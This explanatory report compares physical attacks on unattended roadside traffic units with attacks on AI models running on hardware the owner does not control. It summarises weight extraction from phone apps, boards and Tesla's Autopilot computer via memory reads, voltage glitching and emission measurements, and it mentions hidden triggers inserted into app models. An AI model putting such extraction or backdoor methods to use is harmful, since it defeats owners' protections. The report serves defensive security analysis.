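# Physical attacks on roadside hardware and on deployed AI models: which defences carry over

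## What are roadside units, deployed models and the protections they rely on?

A roadside unit (RSU) is a radio and computer mounted by the road that exchanges signed messages with vehicles and with a traffic centre. It stays on its pole or in its street cabinet for years, usually unattended. AI models now run on similarly exposed hardware. Some are in cameras, cars and phones, while others are on a customer's servers but belong to the company that trained them. In each case, the owner has to leave something valuable within reach of other people. Road agencies and their suppliers have been working on how to protect RSUs for some time, and much of their answer is in public standards.

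### A connected intersection

An ordinary junction with traffic lights has a metal cabinet at the kerb. The cabinet holds a weather-hardened computer, the traffic signal controller, which runs the program that decides who gets a green light, and a set of switches that power the lamps accordingly. Detectors register waiting vehicles and pedestrians. The *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), a draft by the vehicle-engineering body SAE International and three partner associations, calls a junction a "connected intersection" when it also broadcasts the state of its signals and a map of its lanes to vehicles.

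The RSU does the broadcasting. The *Roadside Unit (RSU) Standard*, from the American transport and electrical industry associations AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, allows the unit to be mounted on the traffic-light arm, on a pole or inside the cabinet. A network cable connects it to the cabinet and commonly supplies its power. The matching device in a vehicle is the on-board unit (OBU), which is built in by the carmaker or fitted later. Staff at the traffic centre configure and monitor all this equipment remotely, and a separate authority issues the electronic credentials that let a car authenticate messages from a junction it has not encountered before.

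The US Department of Transportation report *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* lists three kinds of message that roadside units broadcast. The signal phase and timing message (SPaT) gives the current state of each signal and when it may change. The MAP message describes the shape of the intersection. The third carries corrections that make a vehicle's satellite positioning more accurate.

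The guide's first application, a red-light warning, relies on the timing and the map. Corrections improve it, but the guide makes them optional, and the units that carmakers build in often have other means of precise positioning. The controller sends its timing data over a wired link to the RSU, which converts the data to the standard format, signs the message and broadcasts it. An approaching OBU checks the signature, uses the map and the car's position to work out which lane the car is in, and looks up the signal for that lane. It then compares the time left with the car's speed and distance, and warns a driver who is about to run the red light. Times are given in tenths of a second from the start of the hour. At a signal that responds to demand, the length of green varies from cycle to cycle, so the message gives an earliest and a latest end. The guide adds an "assured green end time"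 for cases where the controller has fixed when the green will end. After that, only an event such as an equipment failure or an approaching emergency vehicle can change it.

The RSU also receives the position, speed and heading that OBUs broadcast, and can pass these to the controller. In some cases, the controller can then lengthen a green light for a car that would otherwise be caught in the junction. Buses ask for priority the same way. The centre sends settings, software updates and notices for travellers to the RSU, which sends back status reports and traffic data.

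The RSU does not switch the lamps, so a false broadcast misleads the cars that rely on it while the lamps continue to follow the controller. The RSU also often signs data from other devices. Under the standard, a controller may send its timing unsigned, and the RSU then adds its own signature before transmission. The signing key is therefore more valuable to a thief than the hardware that holds it, because it can authenticate data that the RSU did not produce.

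Deployments range from a few intersections to hundreds. In College Station, Texas, a pilot described by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) put RSUs at five intersections and OBUs on 49 university buses to warn pedestrians and cyclists of turning buses. Maricopa County, Arizona, is equipping 750 intersections and about 400 vehicles, according to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. At that scale, any defence that needs a technician at every pole becomes expensive. The RSU standard calls for remote software updates partly because they avoid sending out a bucket truck and closing a lane.

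The cabinet has a lock, but it may offer little protection. In *Intelligent Transportation Systems Security Control Set Template and Instructions*, Gabel, Sames and colleagues (2023) tell agencies to describe the surroundings of each device, and give the example of a locked cabinet "with a common and easily obtainable key". This is sample text in a form, not a survey finding, but they included it in a federal template as an ordinary case.

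Other road equipment is exposed in the same way. Speed and red-light cameras stand on poles. A toll box in a vehicle identifies it for charging, and a tachograph records how long a lorry driver has driven and rested. Toll boxes and tachographs are in-vehicle units, a wider class than OBUs. Unlike with equipment on a pole, the person with the easiest access to them may also have a reason to tamper. For example, a driver who has exceeded the legal hours benefits if the tachograph shows fewer hours.

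### What weights are, and where they run

An AI model of the current kind is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, write out a very small one:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. The model multiplies x by a table of numbers W, adds b, and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). It then multiplies by V and adds c to get the output z. Training adjusts W, b, V and c until the outputs are good. These learned numbers are the weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training takes a lot of computing power and money, but copying the weights takes very little of either. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model without permission.

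A model can run in three kinds of place, and they differ in who owns the machine and who can lay hands on it.

When a model runs in a data centre, its provider, or a cloud company the provider rents from, owns the hardware and decides who enters the building. Customers send questions over a network and get answers back, without access to the weights. The only people who can touch the machines are staff and contractors of companies the provider has chosen.

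A customer-owned server stands on the customer's premises and runs a model that belongs to someone else. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists the usual motives: cost, choice of model, control over where data stays, quick response, and the need to work without a connection. A hospital might want such a machine so that patient records never leave the building. The hospital's administrators, rather than the model's owner, then hold the passwords and the key to the room. The owner may have no particular reason to distrust the hospital, but it has to consider everyone the hospital lets in.

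An edge device runs an AI model where the data is produced. Oesch and colleagues mention drones, glucose sensors and heartbeat monitors; more familiar examples are cars, cameras and phones. Running the model locally allows real-time decisions, keeps data private, reduces network traffic and works offline. The device usually belongs to its buyer, who can take it home and open it. A stranger can do the same with a camera on a pole or a drone that has come down in a field. Microsoft uses "edge AI" for customers' servers as well as small devices, but the two are better treated separately because more people can reach a device on a lamp post than a server in a locked room.

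Roadside hardware and deployed AI models already overlap. The RSU standard includes local data processing among an RSU's services, and a roadside camera that recognises vehicles with a neural network is both field equipment and an edge device.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of the protections in both fields rely on key pairs. A key pair is two numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the public key, since it is not practical to compute the private key from it. A machine can compute a signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

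A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true. In the security volume of the intersection guide, SAE International calls data trustworthy if, "with high likelihood, it has not been improperly altered", and adds that a broader definition would also cover whether the data was correct to begin with. Microsoft makes the same distinction for AI, noting that a signature proves a document's origin, but the document may still contain text that steers the model into doing harm.

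A passing car cannot tell from a public key alone who holds it. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that both sides already trust, that ties a public key to its holder and to what that holder may do. In North America, the authority for connected vehicles is the Security Credential Management System. The authority revokes a unit's credentials by declaring them invalid, commonly on a published list, so that others stop trusting the unit.

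In mutual authentication, each side proves its identity before they exchange any other data. On the web, usually only one side does this: a browser checks a shop's certificate, but the shop doesn't ask for one in return. Each side usually proves its identity by signing a fresh random number, which requires its private key. If a roadside unit and a traffic centre both do this, each can refuse an impostor.

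### Protecting the box

All of that fails if someone copies the private key. A security module is a small protected chip or box that keeps keys inside and performs the cryptographic operations itself. The RSU's software sends the module a message and receives a signature without having access to the key. *Security Standards and Guidance Documents*, a list by ISO/TC 204, the international committee for intelligent transport, includes two standards for such modules, ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and the American FIPS 140-3. Both grade modules by level, and the higher levels require stronger physical protection.

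The module has to withstand device capture, in which an attacker holds a unit long enough to read its storage, use its debug ports or measure its emissions. A processor's power draw and radio noise vary with the numbers it handles, so measuring them can reveal those numbers. Oesch and colleagues rank this attacker above one who controls only the software and below one with a full laboratory.

Designers can use tamper evidence and tamper response to protect units against capture. Tamper evidence consists of marks or seals that show a unit was opened, so it depends on someone inspecting the unit. Tamper response uses sensors to detect an intrusion and makes the unit act at once, usually by erasing its keys. Some programmable chips that can run AI models already offer tamper response, with voltage and temperature sensors on the chip.

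The remaining tools come from general computing and are designed for machines whose operators may be untrustworthy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Even an administrator with every password should be unable to read the contents. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software and configuration it is running. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each program it loads. On request, it signs these fingerprints with a key rooted in the chip, and a remote verifier compares them with an approved list. A certificate can't replace this check because it only identifies the machine, and an RSU with tampered software may still hold a valid one.

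Together these allow key release, in which the model's owner ships the weights encrypted and hands over the decryption key only after a machine's attestation has passed the check. Because the machine can change afterwards, Microsoft treats the release as a lease, a permission to run that expires unless the machine provides fresh evidence. The same article relies on "physical controls" for what measurement cannot detect, and the roadside experience might be useful there.

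### Three things to protect

Security engineers separate three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, such as an RSU's private key or a model's secret weights. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour unnoticed. It fails when a SPaT message shows green for a lane facing red, or when someone changes the weights of a camera's model so that it overlooks certain vehicles. Availability means that the system works when people need it. It fails when a jammed radio link blocks the red-light warning, or when a heart monitor raises no alarm because its model has stopped running.

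A system can meet one security goal and fail another. Oesch and colleagues point out that a deliberately deceptive image can still fool a model whose weights are perfectly protected.

According to Gabel and colleagues, American planners rate each flow of information low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Because this yields 27 combinations, the national reference architecture groups them into five classes of device. Its page on *Connected Vehicle Roadside Equipment* rates a connected traffic signal system moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability. Ranking integrity above confidentiality makes sense for equipment whose messages are meant for everyone in range. The owner of a costly, unpublished model would probably put confidentiality first, but a city that runs a freely downloadable model in its cameras has no secret in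 the weights and should worry about integrity much as it does for its signals.

The roadside tools were designed to protect a small secret, the signing key, and to guard against false messages. A secret model, by contrast, is a very large file that the machine must use continuously for it to be worth anything. Which of the protections built for unattended road equipment also protect weights on machines that the model's owner does not control?

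## What do people do to roadside and in-vehicle hardware?

An attacker can open and alter a unit, break it, steal it, or jam its radio signals without touching it. The public evidence on these acts is uneven. Police forces and councils have counted more than a thousand damaged or stolen traffic cameras and detectors. Evidence about altered roadside unit (RSU) software comes mostly from researchers, and evidence about jamming an RSU's radio mostly from laboratories.

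Official bodies work from a longer list of threats. The ITU's *Security requirements for roadside units in intelligent transportation systems* (2022), usually called X.1379, is a recommendation from the UN's telecommunications agency. It groups the threats to a roadside unit (RSU) by the part they affect: the hardware, the firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine) and operating system, the applications, and the data. Each threat has a matching requirement. The four groups overlap in practice, because someone who can reach the hardware can often use it to attack the other three.

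For vehicles, the nearest equivalent is UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021. In the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union, a carmaker must show that it has dealt with a list of threats before it can sell a new type of vehicle. Several of these threats require physical access to the car, such as adding electronics that intercept messages, replacing a genuine sensor with another, or extracting cryptographic keys. The list also includes the extraction of proprietary software (product piracy). If the car relies on a neural network, a pirate would also want its weights.

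### Tampering

The best-documented weaknesses in a commercial roadside unit (RSU) became public on 26 August 2025. They affect two models from the Austrian company Kapsch TrafficCom, the RIS-9160 and RIS-9260. Each weakness has a CVE number, the standard reference for a publicly known security flaw, and CVELogic's *kapsch CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* lists six for the manufacturer.

Most of the flaws affect how the units start. *CVE-2025-25734 Detail* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, describes a command prompt that was available during start-up without a password. Anyone who reached it could run their own program before the operating system loaded. The start-up settings did have passwords, but CVELogic records under CVE-2025-25737 that the units did not require strong ones, so an attacker could find them by repeated guessing. *CVE-2025-25733* (2025), from Spain's national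 cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a memory chip, of the kind that normally holds firmware, that "physically proximate attackers" could rewrite as they liked. A fourth flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25736* (2025), affects only the RIS-9260, which came with a developer's debugging tool already switched on that gave complete control of the cellular modem.

An attacker who controls start-up can make an RSU run altered software and still sign messages that passing cars accept. Given that risk, the severity scores look low, at 5.3 out of 10 for the rewritable chip and 6.8 for the weak passwords. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score when the attacker has to touch the device, which is reasonable for a computer in a locked office but much less so for one mounted on a roadside pole. CVELogic also gives an estimated 0.37% chance that someone will exploit the weak passwords in the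 next 30 days. Forecasters base that estimate largely on attacks they observe over networks, so it is a poor guide to the likelihood of physical attacks.

These four entries record flaws, and none describes an attack on a working junction. One of INCIBE's links leads to an article in *Phrack*, a long-running hackers' magazine, so the people who found the flaws seem to have wanted to publish them. Unlike a vandal, a researcher can spend weeks studying a single unit on a bench and find a flaw that affects every unit with the same software. The entries name software versions 3.2, 3.8 and 4.6, so the weaknesses had survived at least two updates.

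People can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the road. On 20 August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration circulated a four-page advisory about "undocumented cellular radios" in some foreign-made battery management systems and inverters, which convert direct current from a solar panel or battery into alternating current. Such parts power road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers, according to *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (Reuters, in TimesLIVE, 2025). The agency warned that someone could switch off many devices at once or quietly extract data. It advised road authorities to list their inverters, scan them for unexpected transmissions, disable or remove any radio they could not account for, and keep the power equipment on a separate part of the network.

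The Federal Railroad Administration followed in January 2026 with *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01*, in which it told railways to treat inverters as networked computers instead of "passive appliances". On remote stretches of line, inverters power level crossings and the detectors for hazards on the track.

The two federal warnings draw on much of the same material, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The transport department said that the highway advisory summarised public and unclassified reporting. The railway alert cites a Reuters story from May 2025 and a report by the energy department. Neither the alert nor Reuters's account of the advisory describes a case in which anyone used one of these radios to do harm. A manufacturer might fit a modem for remote maintenance and leave it out of the manual. The highway advisory did not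 name a country of origin, although many inverters come from China and American officials have said openly that they fear orders from Beijing. The episode does show that a road agency can buy, install and run a device for years without knowing everything inside it. Locks and seals do not prevent this, because the suspect part arrives with the equipment.

### Damage and theft

London has the most complete figures. In August 2023 the city extended its ultra low emission zone (ULEZ), where drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay a daily charge. Transport for London needed around 2,700 additional cameras to enforce the extension, according to ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), a ruling by Britain's information regulator. Opponents of the charge attacked the cameras. Police recorded 767 damaged cameras and 220 stolen ones between 1 April and the end of October 2023, according to ITV's *Nearly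 1,000 Ulez cameras damaged or stolen in seven months* (2023). By then they had arrested five people.

Two months earlier the total had been about half that. BBC's *Ulez* gives roughly 350 reports of damage and 160 of theft over the first five months, but notes that one report can cover several cameras. The two counts may therefore not be strictly comparable, but the attacks clearly did not decline once the wider zone was running.

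Later figures are much less reliable. Activists claimed 4,536 damaged cameras by the spring of 2024. South West Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023* multiplied this by a supposed price of up to £10,000 per camera to reach £45 million. Transport for London replied that the true cost was "significantly lower" but would not give a figure. In January 2025 the ICO upheld Transport for London's refusal to publish its spending on camera hardware. Almost all of that spending since the wider zone opened had gone on repairing vandalism, so publishing the figure would have shown vandals how effective their attacks were. The ruling also mentions a campaigners' database that lists suspected camera sites and the current condition of each camera. Transport for London has never verified the database, but anyone can walk past a camera and see whether it is standing, and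 no operator can keep a pole's location secret for long.

Most of these attackers had no use for the camera itself. On 6 December 2023 contractors put up a new one in south-east London, and somebody cut it down the same day. That evening a second man, unconnected to the first, blew it up with a home-made bomb. Debris flew more than 100 metres and damaged a child's bedroom window, but nobody was hurt. In October 2026 a judge sentenced the bomber to 15 years in prison (Metropolitan Police, *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion*, 2026). A sensor that erases the keys when someone opens the case would have made no difference to either attack, even if it had worked as designed.

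Since May 2026 English councils have faced a similar campaign against traffic-light detectors. Cambridgeshire County Council's *Traffic lights vandalised across the county* (2026) reports that vandals cut the cables of around 200 detectors at some 50 sites within about two weeks. On the bank holiday Monday, somebody vandalised nine junctions and crossings in 50 minutes. A repair typically costs about £250, and a replacement unit between £250 and £1,500. In neighbouring Lincolnshire, ten damaged sensors cost about £8,000 to fix. A group that calls itself the Blade Runners claimed responsibility there, and Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford* quotes its aim of "fighting off intrusive technology". In a video, one member spoke of finding weapons on the streets. The sensors use the same technology as adaptive cruise control in modern cars.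 In September police arrested two people in Devon after footage appeared to show wires being cut above traffic lights, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Conspiracy Theorists Cut Traffic Scanner Wires Over 'Surveillance' Fears* (2026).

The traffic lights in Cambridgeshire kept working because the engineers who designed the system had assumed that detectors fail. Without its detectors, a signal falls back on fixed timings. Queues get longer and drivers are more tempted to jump a red light, but the lights still turn green. A camera whose only job is to recognise something has no such fallback.

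A single campaign can also disable a large share of a network. In Bellevue, Washington, vandals damaged four of eight new speed cameras within about a week of their installation in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Half of Bellevue’s new traffic speed cameras vandalized* (2026). In France, the extreme case, Yellow Vest protesters vandalised 60% of the country's speed cameras, according to Badree's *How Speed Cameras Are Fighting Off Vandalism (And Bullets)* (2026). A few spares kept for occasional breakages would not cover losses on this scale.

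Thieves, by contrast, want the hardware intact. Stockholm's police received 28 reports of serious theft or damage involving speed cameras between the summer and 2 October 2026, according to Polisen's *Ny våg av fartkamerastölder i Stockholms län* (2026). They would not rule out organised crime, and a neighbouring police region was seeing a similar series. During an earlier wave in 2022, The Local (2022) valued each camera at around 250,000 kronor. Hans Liwång of the Swedish Defence University believed that organised criminals had noticed demand for the parts and started looting. He thought it unlikely that the parts were going into home-made Russian drones, as a popular theory held. Under either explanation, the buyers wanted lenses and electronics, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone cared about the data or the keys.

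The thefts most relevant to AI were in Winona, Minnesota, where eight number-plate cameras belonging to the company Flock Safety disappeared in August 2026 (Karlsson, 2026, *Stadens övervakningskameror stulna*). Reading a plate takes a recognition model. If that model runs inside the camera, whoever has the eight cameras also has eight copies of the company's weights, whether or not the thieves wanted them.

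A stolen unit that signs messages could do more harm than a stolen lens. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026), a set of teaching slides, says a vehicle needs about 1,040 certificates per year. A car switches certificates about every five minutes so that nobody can track it by its signature. Several are valid at the same time, so someone who obtained a car's on-board unit (OBU) and could use its credentials might pose as several vehicles approaching a junction. If the junction adjusts its lights to the traffic reported in these messages, the fake vehicles might get a longer green light. Researchers have worked out this attack on paper, but there appears to be no public record of a thief trying it.

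Nearly all the incidents that people have counted are failures of availability, although American planners rate integrity as the greater concern for a connected traffic signal. The planners may still be right, because a camera lying on the ground is easy to notice, whereas a copied key or a subtly altered RSU might never be recorded. The counts are good evidence that vandalism is common, but they give little reason to think that subtle tampering is rare.

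### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver uses. Satellite navigation is the easiest target because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint when they arrive. A device small enough to plug into a car's power socket can overpower them.

Most people who use jammers on the road are trying to avoid being tracked. In August 2012 American regulators investigated interference with a satellite-based landing system under test at Newark airport, and traced it to a company pickup truck. The driver admitted to using a jammer to block a tracking device that the employer had installed. A year later the Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of $31,875. In Britain, researchers on a project called Sentinel set up detectors beside roads and reported in 2012 that one of them had picked up more than 60 jamming incidents in six months. The detectors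 couldn't show why the jammers were used, but the obvious explanation is that people were blocking trackers in company vans and stolen cars.

A jammer may also disrupt an RSU or a passing car that it wasn't aimed at. The red-light warning depends on the car's position, and roadside units commonly take their time from navigation satellites. A decent clock can keep time through the few seconds of disruption from a passing jammer, but a jammer running overnight in a parked lorry is harder to cope with.

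Mobile-phone links can be jammed too. Another American driver commuted for well over a year with a phone jammer in the car, apparently to stop other motorists from talking at the wheel, and in 2014 the commission proposed a fine of $48,000. Any roadside unit on that route that relied on a cellular modem would have lost its connection to its traffic centre twice a day. A unit cut off for longer also stops receiving updates about revoked credentials, which matters for the defences discussed later.

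Cars and RSUs exchange safety messages over a separate short-range radio. Regulation 155 lists blocking messages between vehicles as a threat. Slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology call jamming attacks on this kind of radio "well-known" and "highly effective", and note that the radio standards have no built-in security. Signatures are added at a higher layer and cannot recover a message that was blocked.

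The more worrying tests involve jammers designed around the protocol. In the newer, cellular-based version of this radio, vehicles can share airtime without a base station by listening for gaps and reserving their next turns, which makes their transmissions predictable. In *Vehicle-to-Nothing?* (2022), Geoff Twardokus and Hanif Rahbari tested two attacks that exploit this, using simulations and a test bench with commercial vehicle radios. Within seconds, the attacks could cut a chosen vehicle's message delivery rate by 90% or halve the useful capacity of the whole channel. The attacker needs a programmable radio within range but no access to any unit. Such attacks are also harder to notice than continuous noise, because most of the channel looks normal most of the time.

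These results come from bench and computer tests of messages between vehicles, although RSUs use the same technology. There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately jamming the safety radio of a working junction. One explanation is that there is little to gain so far, because a driver who loses the red-light warning can still see the ordinary traffic lights. The incentive would grow if vehicles depended on the messages, or if drivers wanted to jam a device that charged or reported them.

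### The attacker who is allowed to be there

The people in these cases want different things, and they spend very different amounts of time with the hardware.

| Attacker | Usual aim | Time with the hardware | How the operator finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Stop the unit from working | Seconds or minutes | The unit fails |
| Thief | Sell the unit or its parts | Minutes on site, then as long as they like | The unit goes silent |
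| Researcher | Find a flaw and publish it | Weeks, on a bench | The researcher reports it |
| State | Keep a way in, or switch off many units at once | Possibly before delivery | Perhaps never |
| User | Pay less, hide something, or copy what is inside | Years | An inspection, or data that do not add up |

A toll box or tachograph sends or records data for someone other than the driver, who may benefit if that data is false. Regulation 155 lists threats of this kind, including presenting a different identity to a toll system, defeating a monitoring device, and falsifying records of speed or distance. It also gives interference with a gearbox sensor as an example of hardware tampering, and a tachograph uses a sensor there to detect whether the lorry is moving. The driver at Newark is a similar case, since the truck was there with the employer's permission and the tracker in it was against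 the driver's interests.

A customer who runs someone else's model on their own server is in much the same position. They hold the machine lawfully, so nobody will report it missing. They control its power supply, its network connection and who enters the room. If their first attempt to open it goes wrong, they may be able to get another and try again. They can also follow the rules whenever the owner is checking. A vandal has none of these advantages, and a thief has only some of them, because an operator who finds a unit missing knows to stop trusting it. After an attack by its user, a unit may keep reporting normal operation.

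The comparison is limited because tampering with a tachograph is easier to detect than copying a model. If a dishonest driver's tachograph shows the lorry parked in Lyon while a toll gantry records it passing Dijon, an inspector has reason to suspect tampering. A dishonest customer who copies a model leaves the original unchanged, so there is no such discrepancy to find. European law also requires an approved workshop to inspect each tachograph at least every two years, and the police can stop a lorry in between. A model's owner has the right to enter a customer's server room only if the contract grants it.

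A haulier can profit from a false tachograph record every week, while a respectable customer such as a hospital would gain little from copying a licensed model and might face a ruinous lawsuit. But a single administrator with a buyer could copy the model, possibly without the hospital or the model's owner knowing.

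## What can someone who holds the machine take from a deployed AI model?

A hospital's administrator can log in to the server that runs a licensed model, while a thief with a stolen camera has the hardware but probably no password. They have different ways of reaching the weights, so a defence that stops one may not affect the other. Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore sort attackers into four profiles to help designers judge a defence against a particular kind of attacker.

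| Profile | What the attacker can do | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| A1: query access | Choose the inputs and see the outputs that the device normally gives | The user of a phone app |
| A2: software control | Control an app, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected part of the processor | The hospital's administrator |
| A3: device capture | Read storage, use debug ports, measure power draw or emissions, and try to cause limited faults | A thief with a stolen camera |
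| A4: laboratory access | Also strip the packaging from a chip and probe its circuits | A state or a well-funded competitor |

The order only roughly follows the access that each attacker needs. Attacks that make a processor make errors usually require physical access to the hardware, but some also work from software. In 2017 and 2020, researchers broke the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of Arm and Intel processors by misusing the chips' own power controls. Holding a device also doesn't guarantee control of the software running on it, since a thief may never get past a stolen phone's lock screen. Nor does control require holding the device, because an administrator can copy files from a server remotely.

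The profiles also leave out how long the attacker has. If a manufacturer says that its camera withstands device capture, a buyer needs to know whether the attacker is assumed to have an afternoon with one camera or a year with fifty. Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to state how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker has. Spare devices matter because probing a chip can destroy it. The four profiles also don't cover supply-chain tampering, which Oesch and colleagues treat separately, so the undocumented radios in American road equipment would need their own analysis.

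### What the owner can lose

Most obviously, an attacker may take a usable copy of the model's weights. They may instead get an encrypted file that won't run on any other machine, or a new model trained to imitate the original's answers, but neither gives them the weights themselves.

An attacker who can write to the device may change the weights instead of copying them. In 2021 researchers used a tool called DeepPayload to insert hidden behaviour into the models of 54 of 116 Android apps, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models that run on phones and other small devices. The altered models worked normally until a chosen trigger appeared.

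A model can also give wrong answers while its weights are intact. In 2023 another group compromised about 82% of the 320 apps they tried by tampering only with the step that prepares an image for the model.

The remaining loss affects other devices that run the same model. Someone with a copy can search without time pressure for inputs that fool it and use them against every other device in the fleet. In tests from 2024, attempts to fool phone models succeeded 89% of the time when the attacker could examine the model's inner workings, and 10% of the time when they could not.

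Researchers have studied some of these losses more than others. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 61 papers from 2019 to 2025, of which 17 describe attacks and 44 describe defences. (They give the total as 71 in their introduction, but their selection records add up to 61.) About a quarter of the attack papers concern theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers concern attempts to fool the model, which none of the selected defence papers address.

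Commercial interest may explain part of this, since a company that sells a model has a reason to pay for protection against copying. How the reviewers selected papers also affects the counts. Their search for attacks found 192 records and their search for defences only 80, so they discarded a much larger share of the attack papers. Much of the research on deceptive inputs also isn't specific to phones or cameras, so a review limited to on-device models would miss it.

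### Models that anyone can copy

The easiest models to take are those inside phone apps, because the app's installation file often contains the whole model and anyone can download it. Researchers took models this way in two 2024 studies, without opening a phone. In one, they examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In the other, they reported that their tool, DeMistify, could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps. The tool worked around licence checks, and the researchers concluded that the usual encryption and scrambling of code were not enough to protect the models.

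These results are now dated, and much of the defence research since then has focused on keeping the valuable part of a model out of an attacker's reach. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list 15 designs that divide a model, most of them by running the sensitive part in a TEE, and 12 of the 15 date from 2023 or later. Their review doesn't show how many apps on sale use such a design.

Encrypting the stored file only partly protects a model's weights, because a machine normally has to decrypt them to use them. *TESSERA* (Naskar, April 2026) reported recovering every weight of three small models, two for images and one for text, from a Jetson AGX Xavier, a circuit board that Nvidia makes for robots and vehicles. The copies matched the originals byte for byte. Naskar needed administrator rights, but didn't exploit a software flaw or open the hardware. The main processor and the AI accelerator share one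 memory on boards of this kind, and the weights were unencrypted in that memory while the models ran.

The test used a single board and a standard software tool that did nothing to hide the weights, so it shows what happens by default and doesn't show that anyone defeated a protection. Naskar also had a reason to stress the problem, since the same paper proposes a chip design to solve it. But many models run with this default, so the result still matters. The administrator of a customer-owned server would be in a similar position if the owner took no special precautions. Some servers can encrypt their memory, but researchers have found attacks on that too, as a later section explains.

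A thief or an ordinary buyer usually lacks administrator rights. If the device is locked, they have to break in first.

### A car's driving computer

The best public example is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that runs on its own computer in the car. The owner can remove that computer and take it to a workbench. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the announcement of a talk at a hackers' congress in Hamburg, describes how researchers gained full control of one of these computers by briefly disturbing its power supply. They could then extract any code and user data, along with the unique key the computer used to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. The technology site Notebookcheck put the cost of the tools at 600 euros, but the work also took time and specialist knowledge.

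The next generation of Tesla's computer, introduced in 2023, protects the weights separately. Tesla sends them to the car encrypted, a dedicated processor handles the key, and the decrypted weights are supposed to stay inside the AI processor's protected memory. *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on this newer computer, reports that much the same attack still worked. It lists the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract. The keys built into the chip seemed to be safe.

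Kühnapfel and colleagues made 60,083 attempts, of which 292 succeeded, or about one in 206. At their rate of 33 attempts per second, that is roughly one success every six seconds once the board is ready. They measured this on only one chip, and preparing the board took more work than on the older version. The slides don't show a copied model running on another machine. Even so, whoever has the key and the encrypted weights needs little else, and the researchers conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights".

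Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk from December 2025, describes a flaw in the Nvidia chip inside two earlier generations of Tesla's Autopilot computer. The flaw is in start-up code built permanently into the chip, so Tesla can't fix it with an update. The researcher started with an augmented-reality headset that its manufacturer had stopped supporting, and later found that the attack also worked on the car computers. A carmaker's security may therefore depend on the weakest product that uses the same chip.

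In one court case, the people who opened the computer had a good reason. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a young couple in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the recording of what the car's cameras had detected. In October 2024 a hacker working for Angulo and the Benavides Leon family took minutes to find the recording, marked for deletion, in a copy of the computer's storage, as Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla later said it had held the data on its own servers all along. A jury ordered the company to pay $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal.

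The hacker recovered crash data, and the report doesn't mention weights. But both were on the same computer, and stronger locks protect both. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that the same recovery would be impossible after a crash today. Kühnapfel and colleagues also count independent crash investigations and privacy checks among the benefits of their attack, and warn that the opportunity for such work is closing. Manufacturers that lock out thieves will also lock out investigators unless they give investigators another way to access the data.

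### Reading weights from emissions

Even if the manufacturer has closed every software route and debug port, an attacker who holds the device can still measure its power draw or radio noise while the model runs. With measurements from many runs, the attacker can work out statistically which weights best explain the data. Cryptographers have used this method against encryption keys since the 1990s.

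*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied it to a Jetson Nano, a cheap Nvidia board, and recovered some of the weights of an image model. The follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026), recovered weights from a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. It attacked the specialised circuits that most large models now use for their arithmetic, which earlier work had not done. The target model was still tiny by current standards, with two layers of 32 small image filters each.

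Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card running a language model, with glass in between, and detected emissions that depended on what the card was doing. They call this part of their work exploratory. The result suggests that a locked glass cabinet isn't a complete barrier, but it doesn't mean that someone in the corridor could copy a model through a window.

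*Guess My Weight* illustrates the scale of these demonstrations. In October 2026, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered one weight exactly from a network of 67 weights on a simple microcontroller. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 measurements, after taking 50,000 practice measurements with weights they had chosen themselves. They practised on the same physical board they attacked, which is easier than practising on one unit and attacking another. They also targeted the first weight in the network, which is the most convenient one because the attacker decides what number it multiplies.

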